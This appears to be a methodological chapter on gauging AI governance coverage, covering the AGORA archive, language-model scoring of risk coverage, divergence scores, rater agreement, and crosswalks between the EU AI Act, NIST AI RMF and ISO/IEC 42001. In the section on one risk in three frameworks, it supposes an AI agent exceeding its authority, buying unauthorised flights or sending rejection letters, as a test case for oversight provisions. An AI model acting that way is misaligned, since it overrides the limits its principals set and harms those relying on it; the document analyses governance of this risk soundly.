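AGORA's exclusions limit what the grid can show. Arnold, Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, explain that a document qualifies if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI. Screeners therefore reject a bill that mentions AI only in its opening statement of findings. A document doesn't have to use the words "artificial intelligence", so a law on automated decisions can qualify. Screeners generally exclude laws older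 than modern machine learning, even ones broad enough to apply to AI. For example, they exclude the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but include recent federal guidance on how it applies to discriminatory AI. They do this because the body of older law that might apply to AI has no clear limit, and lawyers can dispute whether any particular part of it does.

The archive also covers some jurisdictions more fully than others. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* says the archive aims to include, within a few months, all in-scope federal laws and regulations proposed or enacted since 2020 and all executive orders enacted since then. Staff collect state and foreign documents as they come across them. An empty row among the federal documents is therefore fairly good evidence of a gap in AI-specific federal policy, but an empty row among the state documents may only mean that staff haven't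 collected the relevant ones yet.

One law can also become many documents in AGORA. Its screeners separately enter each of the AI provisions scattered through the annual defence authorisation act. This probably inflates the count of national security documents compared with a subject that Congress handles in one self-contained bill.

### Choosing a model to do the scoring

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot of the MIT and CSET method in which five language models and six human reviewers scored the same six documents. After comparing the results, the team picked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then scored more than 950 documents. CSET reported that the least covered risks were AI welfare and rights, multi-agent risks (those that arise when AI systems interact, such as collusion), and the devaluation of human work.

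Six documents may be enough to eliminate a bad model, but they are too few to test how well a model recognises a rare subject. In a later count, 9 of 684 federal documents mentioned multi-agent risks. At that rate, six documents picked at random would have only about an 8 per cent chance of including one. The pilot could easily have selected a model that was excellent on privacy and poor on multi-agent risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, whose map uses a snapshot of AGORA from 23 March 2026, says a systematic validation study is still in progress.

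One of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's two published warnings about the model's mistakes concerns the category "governance failure", which means rules and oversight that cannot keep up with AI. Nearly every document in AGORA describes some kind of governance, and a model can easily mistake a law that creates an oversight board for one about the danger that oversight will fail. The *AI Governance Map*, an earlier version of the project's dashboard, said that the model did not interpret the category well enough to conclude that governance failure was among the most covered risks.

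On a newer dashboard, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns more generally that the model tends to credit a document with coverage when it contains governance-related language, and advises treating the scores as broad patterns. This error can make risks look covered when they aren't. It also makes the lowest-scoring rows somewhat more believable, because the model found almost no coverage there despite this tendency.

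### Mentions and provisions

The map scores each document from 1 to 3 on every risk. A 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. A 3, which the project calls good coverage, means it gives explicit measures with clear procedures, which usually takes at least a paragraph.

A 2026 comparison of 21 AI governance instruments with 29 risks used a scale from 0 to 3. Some of the same numbers mean different things on the two scales.

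| What the document contains | Score in the MIT and CSET map | Score in the 21-instrument comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the risk | 1 | 0 |
| A mention without any measures | 2 | 1 |
| Specific measures | 3 | 2 |
| Specific measures backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body | 3 | 3 |

The MIT scale scores only a document's provisions, so it cannot support a claim about enforcement. It also measures detail better than legal force. For example, a one-sentence provision in a statute might ban using AI to impersonate a police officer, with a penalty of five years in prison. A scorer could defend a 2 or a 3, because the measure is specific but brief and sets out no procedure. A proposed bill with three pages of reporting requirements would clearly earn a 3, even if Congress never voted on it.

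Bills that never became law are a large part of the archive. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classes the overwhelming majority of the documents as hard law, which it defines as binding obligations that courts or authorities can enforce. According to a summary of the project's April 2026 update by the blogger learnbydoingwithsteven, in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, only 44 per cent of the hard-law documents were in force, while 43 per cent were defunct and 12 per cent were still proposals. If those second-hand figures are right, more than half of the documents classed as binding are not in force. A claim about current rules should count only the documents in force, which may leave a row that looks moderately full nearly empty.

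### Breadth and depth in 684 federal documents

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed analysis of the map's scores in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They used only US federal documents, which avoids the patchy collection of state and foreign ones, and kept the 684 whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Because they included proposals as well as enacted documents, they describe their results as a measure of "documentary attention".

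They calculated two figures for each of 24 risks and 14 sectors of the economy. Breadth is the share of the 684 documents that mention a risk or sector. Depth is the share of the documents mentioning it that score a 3 on it. The table gives some of their counts and the breadth calculated from those counts.

| Risk or sector | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents that score a 3 | Depth |
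|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 22.0% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 39.0% | 107 | 40.1% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 5.6% | 17 | 44.7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 26.3% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 | 5.3% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1.3% | 1 | 11.1% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | Undefined |
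| Finance and insurance (sector) | 93 | 13.6% | 36 | 38.7% |

Three of the risks, including toxic content and environmental harm, have 38 mentions each, but 17 documents cover toxic content in detail and only 2 cover environmental harm in detail. Counting mentions would make the three look equally neglected. Depth can also mislead, because more than four times as many documents cover AI system security in detail as cover toxic content, even though toxic content has twice the depth. The number of documents that score a 3 is more useful than either percentage for judging whether detailed federal documents exist at all.

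More documents score a 3 on governance failure than on any other risk. On its earlier dashboard, the Initiative warned against using this category. Hung's team reports scoring instructions that address this by counting a document only if it explains how governance might fail. But the newer dashboard's warning about governance language suggests that the instructions did not fully solve the problem, so the count of 107 is probably too high.

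Percentages for the smallest rows are sensitive to small errors. Only one of the nine documents on multi-agent risks scores a 3, so changing a single score could move the depth from 11 per cent to zero or 22. The number of mentions could also be wrong. If the model wrongly detected multi-agent risks in 1 per cent of the other documents, about seven of the nine mentions could be false. Hung and colleagues flag every risk and sector with 34 mentions or fewer for this reason. Neither kind of error would change the conclusion that multi-agent risks get little attention, since even fifteen mentions would be few.

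AI welfare, meaning the treatment of AI systems that might be able to feel, scored zero in all 684 documents. A zero is the strongest evidence of thin coverage, because the model that scored the documents tends to give too much credit for coverage. AGORA excludes older laws, but this matters less here than for most risks because there is no large body of older law on the welfare of machines. Its exclusion of passing mentions matters more, since a bill that raised AI welfare only in its findings, with no operative text on AI, would not be in AGORA. The zero supports the claim that no AI-specific federal policy in the archive dealt with AI welfare up to January 2026, but it doesn't show that no federal document ever mentioned it.

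### Comparing coverage with expert ratings

Hung and colleagues compared the counts with ratings from a separate survey of 272 experts to see whether the sectors most at risk get the most attention. The MIT AI Risk Initiative ran the survey in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously over several rounds, in this case three. Anonymity keeps well-known members from dominating, and repeated rounds let people correct their views. The experts came from 37 countries, according to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk*. Among other things, they rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

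Finance and insurance received a median rating of 5 on 17 of the 24 risks, but fewer than 30 per cent of the documents on any broad group of risks mention the sector. This makes it the study's main example of a mismatch between ratings and coverage.

Hung's team measured each mismatch with a divergence score:

divergence = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − sector's share

The first part converts a rating from 1 to 5 into a number from 0 to 1. The sector's share is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. For finance and fraud, the rating is 5, which converts to 1. Roughly 32 of the 160 documents that mention fraud also mention finance, so the share is about 0.2. The divergence is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

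A score of 0.8 out of a possible 1 sounds alarming, but to bring it down to zero every federal document on AI fraud would have to mention finance. There is no reason why they all should. The study's category covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and its examples include plagiarism in schools and humiliating sexual images as well as impersonation for money. A bill against fake nude pictures of classmates has no need to mention banks, but it lowers the finance sector's share. (The appendix prints that definition beside cyberattacks and weapons, and the definition of cyberattacks and weapons beside fraud. If the model scored documents with the definitions swapped in the same way, the two rows of counts would be swapped as well.)

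The scoring method makes most divergence scores positive, as Hung and colleagues acknowledge. The middle rating of 3 converts to 0.5, so a sector with that rating shows a shortfall on a risk unless at least half of the documents on that risk mention the sector. The documents contain 2,662 sector mentions in total, or about 3.9 of the 14 sectors per document, so the average sector appears in only 28 per cent of them. If experts had rated every sector a 3 and every sector had appeared in 28 per cent of documents, all 14 would have had a divergence of 0.22. The average divergence would be zero only if the mean rating were about 2.1, but the experts mostly gave ratings of 3 or more.

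By the same arithmetic, a sector with a rating of 5 and the average share of 28 per cent would have a divergence of 0.72. If documents on fraud mention about as many sectors as other documents do, only 0.08 of the finance score of 0.8 reflects a shortage of references to finance compared with other sectors. The rest comes from the experts' rating and from the formula, which compares that rating with a share that is usually low.

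Hung and colleagues therefore present the scores as a relative ranking of sectors, not as the size of any gap. To get one figure for each sector, they square its 24 divergences, average them and take the square root. This gives extra weight to large divergences, so a sector with divergences of 0.8 and 0 on two risks gets 0.57, while a sector with 0.4 on both gets 0.4. Squaring also removes the minus signs. If 80 per cent of the documents on a risk mention a sector that experts rated 3, the sector gets more attention than its rating warrants and the divergence is −0.3, but this raises the sector's figure as much as a shortfall of 0.3 would.

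A second version of the score includes depth. It replaces the sector's share with the square root of the product of that share and an adjusted depth, which is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the actual depth. The 0.1 keeps a sector's coverage above zero when every mention is shallow. Suppose that 38.7 per cent of the fraud documents that mention finance score a 3, the same as finance's depth overall. The adjusted depth is then 0.45, the square root of 0.2 × 0.45 is 0.30, and the divergence falls from 0.8 to 0.7. Finance looks slightly better because the documents that mention it are often detailed. A sector that many documents mention only superficially would look worse. Finance and health care still have the two largest scores.

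The study's robustness checks changed the ranking very little. One replaced 0.1 with 0.05. Another dropped AI welfare, which no document mentions, so each sector's whole rating counts as divergence. Both are sensible checks on the formula, but they use the same archive, model scores and expert ratings as the original ranking, so an error in any of those would affect the checks too.

It is also unclear what a high rating implies about the law. If the experts judged finance under existing banking and securities rules, a 5 suggests that those rules are not enough. If they were thinking of how attractive banks are to fraudsters, a 5 has little bearing on the rules. The panel was also international, while the documents are all American.

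### Why finance looks bare

Finance is one of the most heavily regulated sectors, but most of its regulation predates modern AI and applies to banks and traders whatever software they use. AGORA leaves out such law. Legislators who think existing rules already cover AI fraud have less reason to write new ones, so a heavily regulated sector may have few AI-specific documents because so much general law already applies to it.

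Suppose the probability that Congress and the agencies would write few AI-specific documents on finance is 0.6, whether the sector is exposed or existing law already covers the problem. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so finding few documents is not evidence for or against a gap. If regulators write fewer new rules when existing ones are enough, the ratio is below 1 and finding few documents is slight evidence against a gap.

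Hung and colleagues say that low coverage doesn't necessarily mean inadequate governance, since general laws, sector regulation, state measures or private standards may protect people. They still think finance and health care deserve attention, because AI may bring problems that general rules don't fully address, such as opaque decisions and manipulation by algorithms. That is a reasonable argument for a closer look, but it rests on what AI might do in those sectors, and the divergence scores add little to it. Only a legal analysis of the older rules can determine whether they adequately address these problems.

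The scoring could also make the finance count too low. According to the blogger's summary of the April update, the model classifies sectors reliably only when a document uses explicit sector terms. It could therefore fail to count a bill on scams under finance if the bill refers to "consumers" and "payments" but never to banks or insurers.

### Who scored the documents

Whether a low score reflects the document or the scorer depends on how consistently people and models apply the categories. Some evidence comes from AGORA's own staff, who tag each document with any of 77 themes, such as bias or harm to health. One person does the tagging and another reviews it. As a test, Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate pairs of people. The pairs agreed on 91.4 per cent of their decisions. (The paper calls this figure Guilford's g, but the lowest value for a single tag is 71.4, which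 is exactly 15 agreements in 21 documents, so it appears to be plain percentage agreement.)

Most tags don't apply to most documents, which inflates raw agreement. With 77 tags and 21 documents, each pair made 1,617 decisions, and the two pairs disagreed on about 139. The average AGORA document had 10.2 tags. If the test documents were typical, each pair applied about 214 tags, and only about 145 of those matched. So each pair left out roughly one in three of the tags that the other applied, even though these were trained people with a detailed codebook and a reviewer. A gap claim depends on these same decisions about whether a subject is present.

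Raters also disagree about a single law. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters independently classified 87 requirements that the EU's AI Act places on high-risk systems. For one category, Fleiss's kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.73, with scores for pairs of raters ranging from 0.46 to 0.83. The study also points to a difficulty for any grid of named risks. Article 9 of the Act requires companies to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights in general. Someone scoring the Act on a particular health risk that it never names could give it a zero, even though a company that ignored that risk might well be breaking the law.

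One analyst did the 21-instrument comparison and published the scores with the excerpts and reasoning behind them. This makes individual scores easy to challenge, but there is no measure of how often another person would have given the same ones.

| Source of the scores | Who scored | How documents got in | Likely direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA's thematic tags | People, one tagging and one reviewing | Screeners judged that the document directly addresses AI | Either way |
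| The MIT and CSET map, including the scores used by Hung and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The document is in AGORA | Too much coverage, especially of governance failure |
| The 21-instrument comparison | One analyst | The analyst chose it for prominence, geography and relevance to the most advanced AI | Too little coverage, by design |

The model's errors probably vary by subject. Even if it tends to overstate coverage in general, it may miss a provision on multi-agent risks that uses the term "coordinated autonomous platforms".

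### Averages over documents with other purposes

The analyst scored 21 instruments against 29 risks, and the 609 scores averaged 0.64 out of 3. The analyst then grouped the risks into eight categories. In 58 per cent of instrument-category pairs, the instrument did not address the category at all, and in 30 per cent it only mentioned it. It contained specific provisions in 10 per cent, and provisions with enforcement mechanisms in 2 per cent. Category averages ranged from 0.30 for economic and systemic risks to 1.04 for alignment and control of AI. The analyst concluded that the gap was enormous.

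Part of that low average was inevitable because the instruments include voluntary documents, such as company policies and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a summit in 2023. Such documents can hardly earn a 3, which requires outside enforcement. Google DeepMind's safety framework scored 0.0 on economic and systemic risks. DeepMind wrote it to manage dangerous abilities in its own models, so the zero is unsurprising and is little evidence about whether anyone protects workers or markets.

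A risk's average score falls whenever a document on another subject joins the set. Suppose five of 21 instruments have specific provisions on a risk, each scoring 2, and the other 16 score 0. The average is 10 ÷ 21, or 0.48. If ten more AI companies publish safety policies that don't address the risk, the average falls to 10 ÷ 31, or 0.32, even though the five instruments protect people as well as before.

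Averages can also put risks in the wrong order. If one binding law bans a practice and fines offenders, and the other 20 instruments don't mention it, its average score is 3 ÷ 21, or 0.14. If all 21 instruments mention another practice only as a concern in their preambles, its average is 1. The second practice looks seven times better covered, although none of the instruments requires anyone to act on it.

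Reporting the highest score in each row avoids both problems. The banned practice gets a 3, and the practice that everyone deplores gets a 1. But a European law with a 3 doesn't protect people in the United States, so the highest score has to be taken separately for each jurisdiction. A risk whose highest score in a jurisdiction is 0 or 1 is a candidate for a gap there, whatever the average. Because the highest score depends heavily on one document, somebody has to read that document and check the score.

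The choice of documents may also explain the analyst's main pattern, that alignment risks score well and economic risks badly. The analyst argued that this happens because governance follows what institutions already know how to do. But the analyst chose documents partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI, and such documents tend to concentrate on alignment and security. The corpus did not include labour law, competition law or financial regulation, which would probably have scored better on economic risks. If economic risks still scored near zero with a few documents of that kind added, the analyst's explanation would be much more convincing.

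### Checking a thin row

Before claiming a gap because few documents cover a risk, a researcher should check the scores behind that count. For multi-agent risks in the federal study, the researcher should first read the nine documents that mention them to see whether they are actually about AI systems that interact, and which are in force. If the 44 per cent figure for hard law applied to these nine, only about four would be in force.

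The other 675 documents matter more, because a false gap would come from coverage the model missed in them. Reading a random sample is safer than searching for terms such as "collusion" and "swarm", but the sample has to be fairly large. If a researcher reads 100 of the 675 and finds nothing on multi-agent risks, the model could still have missed up to about 18 documents, at 95 per cent confidence, which is twice the number it found. To be equally confident that it missed fewer than nine, the researcher would have to read about 190 and find nothing. Most of these entries are sections of longer laws, so this may take a few days.

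The study includes nothing after 20 January 2026, so it leaves out the June 2026 order on advanced AI and security and the September order on terminology. Anyone who repeats its counts in December 2026 as a description of current policy is making a claim about almost eleven months of documents that nobody scored. AGORA adds federal documents within a few months, so searching its newer entries would cover most of that period.

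## Crosswalks between frameworks

Scoring documents one at a time against a list of risks shows which of them mention each risk. People who have to follow several documents usually want to compare them with each other, and for that they use a crosswalk, a table that links the elements of one framework to those of another. A hospital that already follows one standard can use a crosswalk to see which parts of a new law it still has to address. Analysts also use crosswalks to look for gaps, and report one wherever an item in one framework has no match in the other.

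Crosswalks in AI governance often link three documents. The EU's AI Act is binding law. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance that groups outcomes for organisations to aim at under four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and accredited bodies can certify organisations that meet it.

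### What a link can record

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, set out NIST's method for making crosswalks. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy but expect it to work for other subjects. They complain that many existing mappings record that two items are related without explaining how, so users have to guess what a link means.

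Before linking anything, the mapper should write down who will use the crosswalk and why, which kinds of element it will link, which direction it will run in, and how exhaustive it will be. The last two matter most for gap claims. Checking each AI RMF item for a counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 can show which AI RMF items lack one, but it is not a search for unmatched ISO items. Scarfone and colleagues advise checking pairs in the opposite direction even when the finished table will run only one way, because this sometimes reveals missed links.

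There are four styles of mapping, three of which are described here. A concept crosswalk records only that two elements are related. A structural mapping records the hierarchy of a document, such as which subcategories belong to which category. A supportive mapping records whether one element is one way to achieve another, a necessary part of achieving it, or a prerequisite for it. It can also record that two elements contradict each other, whereas a concept crosswalk records contradictory rules and matching rules in the same way.

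The fourth style, set theory mapping, is the most useful for gap claims because it records how far the content of two elements overlaps. The mapper picks one of five relations and states whether it is based on the elements' wording, their meaning, or what happens when somebody carries them out. The basis can change which relation applies. For example, an item in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework covers credentials for "devices, users and processes", and its counterpart in the NIST Privacy Framework covers credentials for "individuals, processes, and devices". The two items only intersect in wording, since each has a word the other lacks, but they are equal in meaning if "users" and "individuals" refer to the same people.

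Suppose someone claims that no document requires A, and a mapper compares A with B, a provision in an existing document. The table shows how each relation between A and B would affect the claim if only a specific provision counts as coverage.

| Relation of A to B | What it means | Effect on the claim that nothing requires A |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B have the same content | Refutes it |
| Subset of | B contains all of A and more | Refutes it |
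| Superset of | A contains all of B and more | Refutes it for part of A only |
| Intersects with | A and B overlap, and each has content the other lacks | Refutes it for part of A only |
| No relationship | A and B do not overlap | Leaves it standing as far as B is concerned |

The labels "superset of" and "intersects with" don't measure how much of A a rule covers. A rule that covers nine tenths of A and a rule that covers one tenth both get the label "superset of". NIST therefore lets mappers add a number for the strength of each relationship, on a scale they choose. In Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), which links ISO/IEC 42001 to a catalogue of security controls, every "subset of" in the opening clauses has a strength of 10 and every "intersects with" a strength of 5, so the numbers there add no information to the labels.

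### Blank cells and filled cells

Scarfone and colleagues recommend that most mappings record only the strongest direct relationships. They argue that recording every indirect or tenuous one would produce so many links that the crosswalk would lose its value. This advice suits a compliance officer who wants to know where to look first. But it means that a blank cell may indicate a weak match, an indirect match or no match, so an analyst who counts every blank as a gap will report false gaps.

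Suppose a mapper who follows this advice records six in ten of the provisions that a gap claimant would accept as coverage. A blank cell then gives the same evidence of a gap as an empty search with recall of 0.6. If only one provision could fill the gap, a blank cell raises the probability of a gap from 0.5 to 0.71. That is useful evidence, but the claimant still needs to read the document.

*National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn and colleagues, 2024) describes NIST's online catalogue of crosswalks. Each entry has a field labelled "Comprehensive", where "Yes" means that the mapper dealt with every element of one of the documents, but not necessarily that they recorded every link each element has.

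Some blank entries in a crosswalk are headings. The Secure Controls Framework mapping marks clause 5.0 of ISO/IEC 42001, "Leadership", as having no relationship to any control because that clause is only a group title. Clause 5.1, "Leadership and commitment", which belongs to that group, has 19 links. Software that counted "No Relationship" rows would wrongly report that the catalogue does not cover leadership.

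A filled cell in a crosswalk can hide a gap. NIST hosts a concept crosswalk from the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 that gives all 59 subcategories under Govern, Map and Measure at least one partner in the ISO standard. Anyone looking for blanks would conclude that the standard covers everything in those three functions, but some of the links are weak. Govern 1.7 calls for procedures to decommission AI systems safely. Its only partner is B.6.2.6, "AI system operation and monitoring", an item in Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls in Annex A. That item may address retiring a system, or it may deal only with running one.

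The same crosswalk contains mistakes that users could easily copy. Under Govern 3.2, which covers responsibilities for overseeing AI, it lists B.3.2 as "Management review inputs". Elsewhere in the table, B.3.2 is "AI roles and responsibilities", which fits Govern 3.2 much better. Looking up the title would lead to a different clause than looking up the number.

### Why links do not chain

Some pairs of documents have no crosswalk, so people may try to infer one by joining two existing crosswalks. If A corresponds to B and B corresponds to C, then A seems to correspond to C, but it may not.

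Joining crosswalk links through a shared item can pair requirements that don't match. The NIST-hosted crosswalk links both Govern 1.7, on decommissioning, and Measure 2.4, on monitoring AI systems in production, to B.6.2.6. Joining these links would pair decommissioning with monitoring, but a company can monitor its running systems closely and have no plan for shutting one down.

Whether two mappings can be chained depends on their set relations. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, provided that both links rest on the same rationale. If B only intersects C, we can't infer how A relates to C, whether A is a subset of B or intersects it, because A and C may overlap with different parts of B. Most of the links from ISO/IEC 42001 in the Secure Controls Framework mapping are intersections, so few chains through that mapping are valid. Scarfone and colleagues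 also warn against assuming that supportive links can be chained, because A may support B in a different way than B supports C when each mapper had their own purpose and assumptions.

NIST's catalogue has a tool that automatically chains links between documents. Keller and colleagues describe how a user might compare SP 800-171, a set of NIST security requirements, with the Cybersecurity Framework through SP 800-53, NIST's large collection of controls. Requirement 3.4.1 links to control CM-8, which links to four subcategories of the Cybersecurity Framework, so the user can read those four instead of searching the whole framework. But NIST treats derived links as neither verified nor authoritative. Even if both links are "equal", an organisation that meets one requirement does not necessarily comply with the other.

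A chain of crosswalks also misses more correspondences than either crosswalk alone. If each of two crosswalks independently records 60% of the real correspondences, a chain that needs a link from each finds only 36%. Keller and colleagues call derived links a foundation for gap analysis, and such links are a good way to find provisions worth reading. But the absence of a derived link is even weaker evidence of a gap than a blank in either crosswalk.

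### One risk in three frameworks

One risk is that an AI agent exceeds its authority. For example, an agent that is allowed to book train tickets for a company's staff might buy a first-class flight, or another company's agent that is allowed to rank job applicants but not contact them might send rejection letters. A full answer to this risk might have four parts: somebody decides and records what the agent is allowed to do, the system blocks anything else, people notice if the agent breaks the limits, and they can stop it.

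A yes-or-no mapping of human oversight across three frameworks is quick to make. Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight, Map 3.5 of the AI RMF covers processes for human oversight, and ISO/IEC 42001 has items on the intended use of an AI system and on operation and monitoring. All three cells are filled, so the crosswalk shows no gap.

Assigning a set relation requires reading the provisions. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page that gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can detect anomalies, override or reverse the output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Oversight must match the system's level of autonomy. These requirements cover noticing problems and stopping the system, but the Article doesn't expressly require limits on what the system may do without approval, though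 a provider could build in such limits as an oversight measure. The Article also covers matters outside the risk, such as people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, so the relation is "intersects with".

The Act's scope makes the overlap smaller. Its list of high-risk uses includes employment, so the recruitment agent probably falls under Article 14 and the ticket-buying agent probably doesn't.

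Any organisation can apply the AI RMF to any AI system. Govern 3.2 calls for policies that define who is responsible for what when people and AI work together, and Measure 2.4 calls for monitoring in production. Manage 2.4 calls for ways to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. Measure 2.6 mentions a system operating beyond its "knowledge limits", but the phrase refers to the system's knowledge, so a mapper who matched on the word "limits" would record coverage that isn't there.

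Each of these items only intersects with the risk, but together they address three of its four parts, at least in general terms. Set relations compare elements in pairs, so a column of "intersects with" entries does not show that any part is uncovered. A mapper has to combine the partial matches before claiming a gap. Here the uncovered part is a specific requirement that the system block actions outside its authority.

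Mapping a framework to ISO/IEC 42001 requires the standard's full text, which ISO sells. Public crosswalks mostly give clause titles, and a title such as "Intended use of the AI system" isn't enough to tell whether the clause would require any limit on an agent's permissions. A mapper without a copy should enter "unknown" rather than "no relationship", because they can't rule out a relationship without reading the clause.

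| Document | Yes or no | Set relation, by function | Part of the risk left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes | Intersects with | Agents outside the high-risk uses; an express requirement to block actions beyond the agent's authority |
| NIST AI RMF, four subcategories | Yes | Each intersects with the risk | A specific requirement to block actions beyond the agent's authority |
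| ISO/IEC 42001, from titles | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

So the yes-or-no version shows no gap, while the version with set relations shows a candidate gap in two documents and an open question in the third. The candidate gap is unconfirmed because the mapper compared the risk with only one article of the AI Act. Another, Article 9, requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks generally, and it would take legal analysis to decide whether it might oblige the recruitment company to restrict its agent.

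### Close and weak matches

Grading filled cells is another way to make them more informative. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) maps a list of risks built by Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, to 18 outside frameworks. Its main table has a row for each of eight risk categories, and each cell shows a close match, a weaker match or none.

Eticas's row for agentic AI has close matches in five of the 18 frameworks, weak matches in two (the EU AI Act and the AI RMF), and blanks in the other 11, including ISO/IEC 42001. Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that governance has a structural gap because the binding frameworks date from before AI agents came into wide use. The gap covers 11 frameworks if weak matches count as coverage and 13 if they don't. A reader using the NIST-hosted crosswalk would probably fill the ISO cell that Eticas leaves blank,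 because the crosswalk's ISO items on monitoring apply to any AI system.

At least one of the eleven blanks in the Eticas table looks wrong. The table shows no match of any strength between agentic AI and the MIT repository. But one of the agentic category's two sub-groups concerns systems of several agents, including coordination failures and conflicting objectives, and the MIT taxonomy of AI risks has a category for multi-agent risks.

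Publication dates also probably don't fully explain which frameworks cover agentic risks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues write that the only frameworks with direct coverage date from 2025 or later, but their table also shows a close match with AIR 2024, a taxonomy of risks drawn from eight government regulations and sixteen company policies. At least one of those documents presumably included something close to an agentic risk by 2024.

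Each cell shows the best match among a category's subcategories, so if one of seven subcategories matches a framework closely, the cell is marked close even if the other six match nothing. The labels are also a matter of judgement. In a subcategory on unequal outcomes for protected groups, which Eticas publishes in full as an example, it counts the AI Act's ban on social scoring as a close match, although the paper describes the ban as narrower than the Act's general rules on bias. Eticas's own auditors assign the matches by hand and treat them as tentative, and the paper gives no figure for how often two auditors would agree.

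Most crosswalks risk missing a category the mapper forgot, because a table whose rows are the mapper's own categories has no row for it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues guard against this by also mapping in the other direction, starting from the twelve risk areas in NIST's profile for generative AI. Their taxonomy covered seven directly and four partly, but had no place for intellectual property. They prefer "named gaps over weak matches" and tell users to look elsewhere for copyright and patents. This is a good rule for anyone who publishes a crosswalk, because a blank that the mapper has checked and explained is much better evidence of a gap than an unexplained one.

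### Differences that remain after mapping

Even a perfectly graded crosswalk may link items that cannot substitute for each other. Dhiman (2026) argues in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* that the AI Act, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 differ in three ways that no mapping can remove.

Frameworks matched in a crosswalk can differ in legal status. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation runs a proper management system, not that any particular product complies with the AI Act. Dhiman calls treating it as proof of legal compliance a category error. Under Article 40 of the Act, however, the EU can adopt harmonised standards, and a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

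The documents also cover different things. The Act regulates AI systems and the companies that supply or use them, based on each system's purpose. The AI RMF is structured around the work of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 around the organisation. A company-wide policy on data quality may satisfy the ISO standard without showing that the data behind one recruitment tool meets Article 10 of the Act.

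The EU AI Act and the NIST AI RMF define risk differently. The Act treats a use as high-risk if it belongs to a category that legislators drew up in advance, while the AI RMF has each organisation measure risk in context. A credit-scoring system is therefore high-risk under the Act even if the bank's own measurements suggest little danger. Because of this difference, Dhiman wants organisations to record all three verdicts and never average them.

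A crosswalk row can be filled even when the documents it lines up treat the same system differently, as the ticket-buying agent shows. Dhiman's table has a row for risk and impact assessment that matches Article 9 of the Act with the AI RMF's Map and Measure functions and clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation that follows all three documents would have to assess the agent under the ISO standard and would be encouraged to do so by the AI RMF, but would probably have no such duty under the Act, because Article 9 applies only to high-risk systems. All 24 cells in the table are filled, although Dhiman thinks the three documents address agentic systems only partially.

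A crosswalk can record these differences by adding columns for legal status, scope and the kind of risk assessment, much as Dhiman does with his five "layers" of comparison. But the extra columns don't turn a link into evidence that following one document satisfies another. How much these differences matter to a gap claim depends on its standard of coverage. If the claim is that no framework has a specific provision on a risk, a voluntary provision refutes it as well as a law does. If the claim is that nobody has to do anything about the risk, only the AI Act's entry counts against it, unless a contract or another law makes the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory.

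### Crosswalks by language model

Reading every pair of provisions is slow, so mappers have begun to use language models for it. Semitsu and colleagues at Japan's AI Safety Institute proposed a procedure for this and published a test of part of it in April 2026.

One study compared the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute with each of nine other public documents. It compared them under 15 types of activity, such as safety evaluation, data quality and international cooperation, rather than linking their provisions directly. ChatGPT-5.2 extracted the relevant activities from each document and sorted them under the 15 headings. For each pair of documents, five other models then summarised what each document had under each heading, described the differences, and rated the similarity from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

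Three AI safety researchers rated two of the nine pairs, which compared the British agenda with President Biden's 2023 order on AI and with the 2025 US action plan on AI. The models' ratings differed from theirs by an average of 1 to 2 points on a scale of 0 to 5. In the published ratings, two of the researchers differed from each other by an average of 0.8 points. Giving every comparison a 2 without reading the documents would have produced a difference of 1.1 points from the researchers' ratings, and the models were at best about as close as that.

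The test also left out the extraction step, which Semitsu and colleagues ran once, with one model, and did not check for errors. The researchers rated similarity while looking at the extracted activities and the models' summaries, so they would probably have missed any passage that ChatGPT missed.

If either document has no extracted activity under a heading, the score is 0. Overlooking a passage can therefore produce the same score as two detailed policies that take opposite approaches. The model also had to put each activity under exactly one heading, so a plan to share security test results could be placed under information sharing and be missing from safety evaluation.

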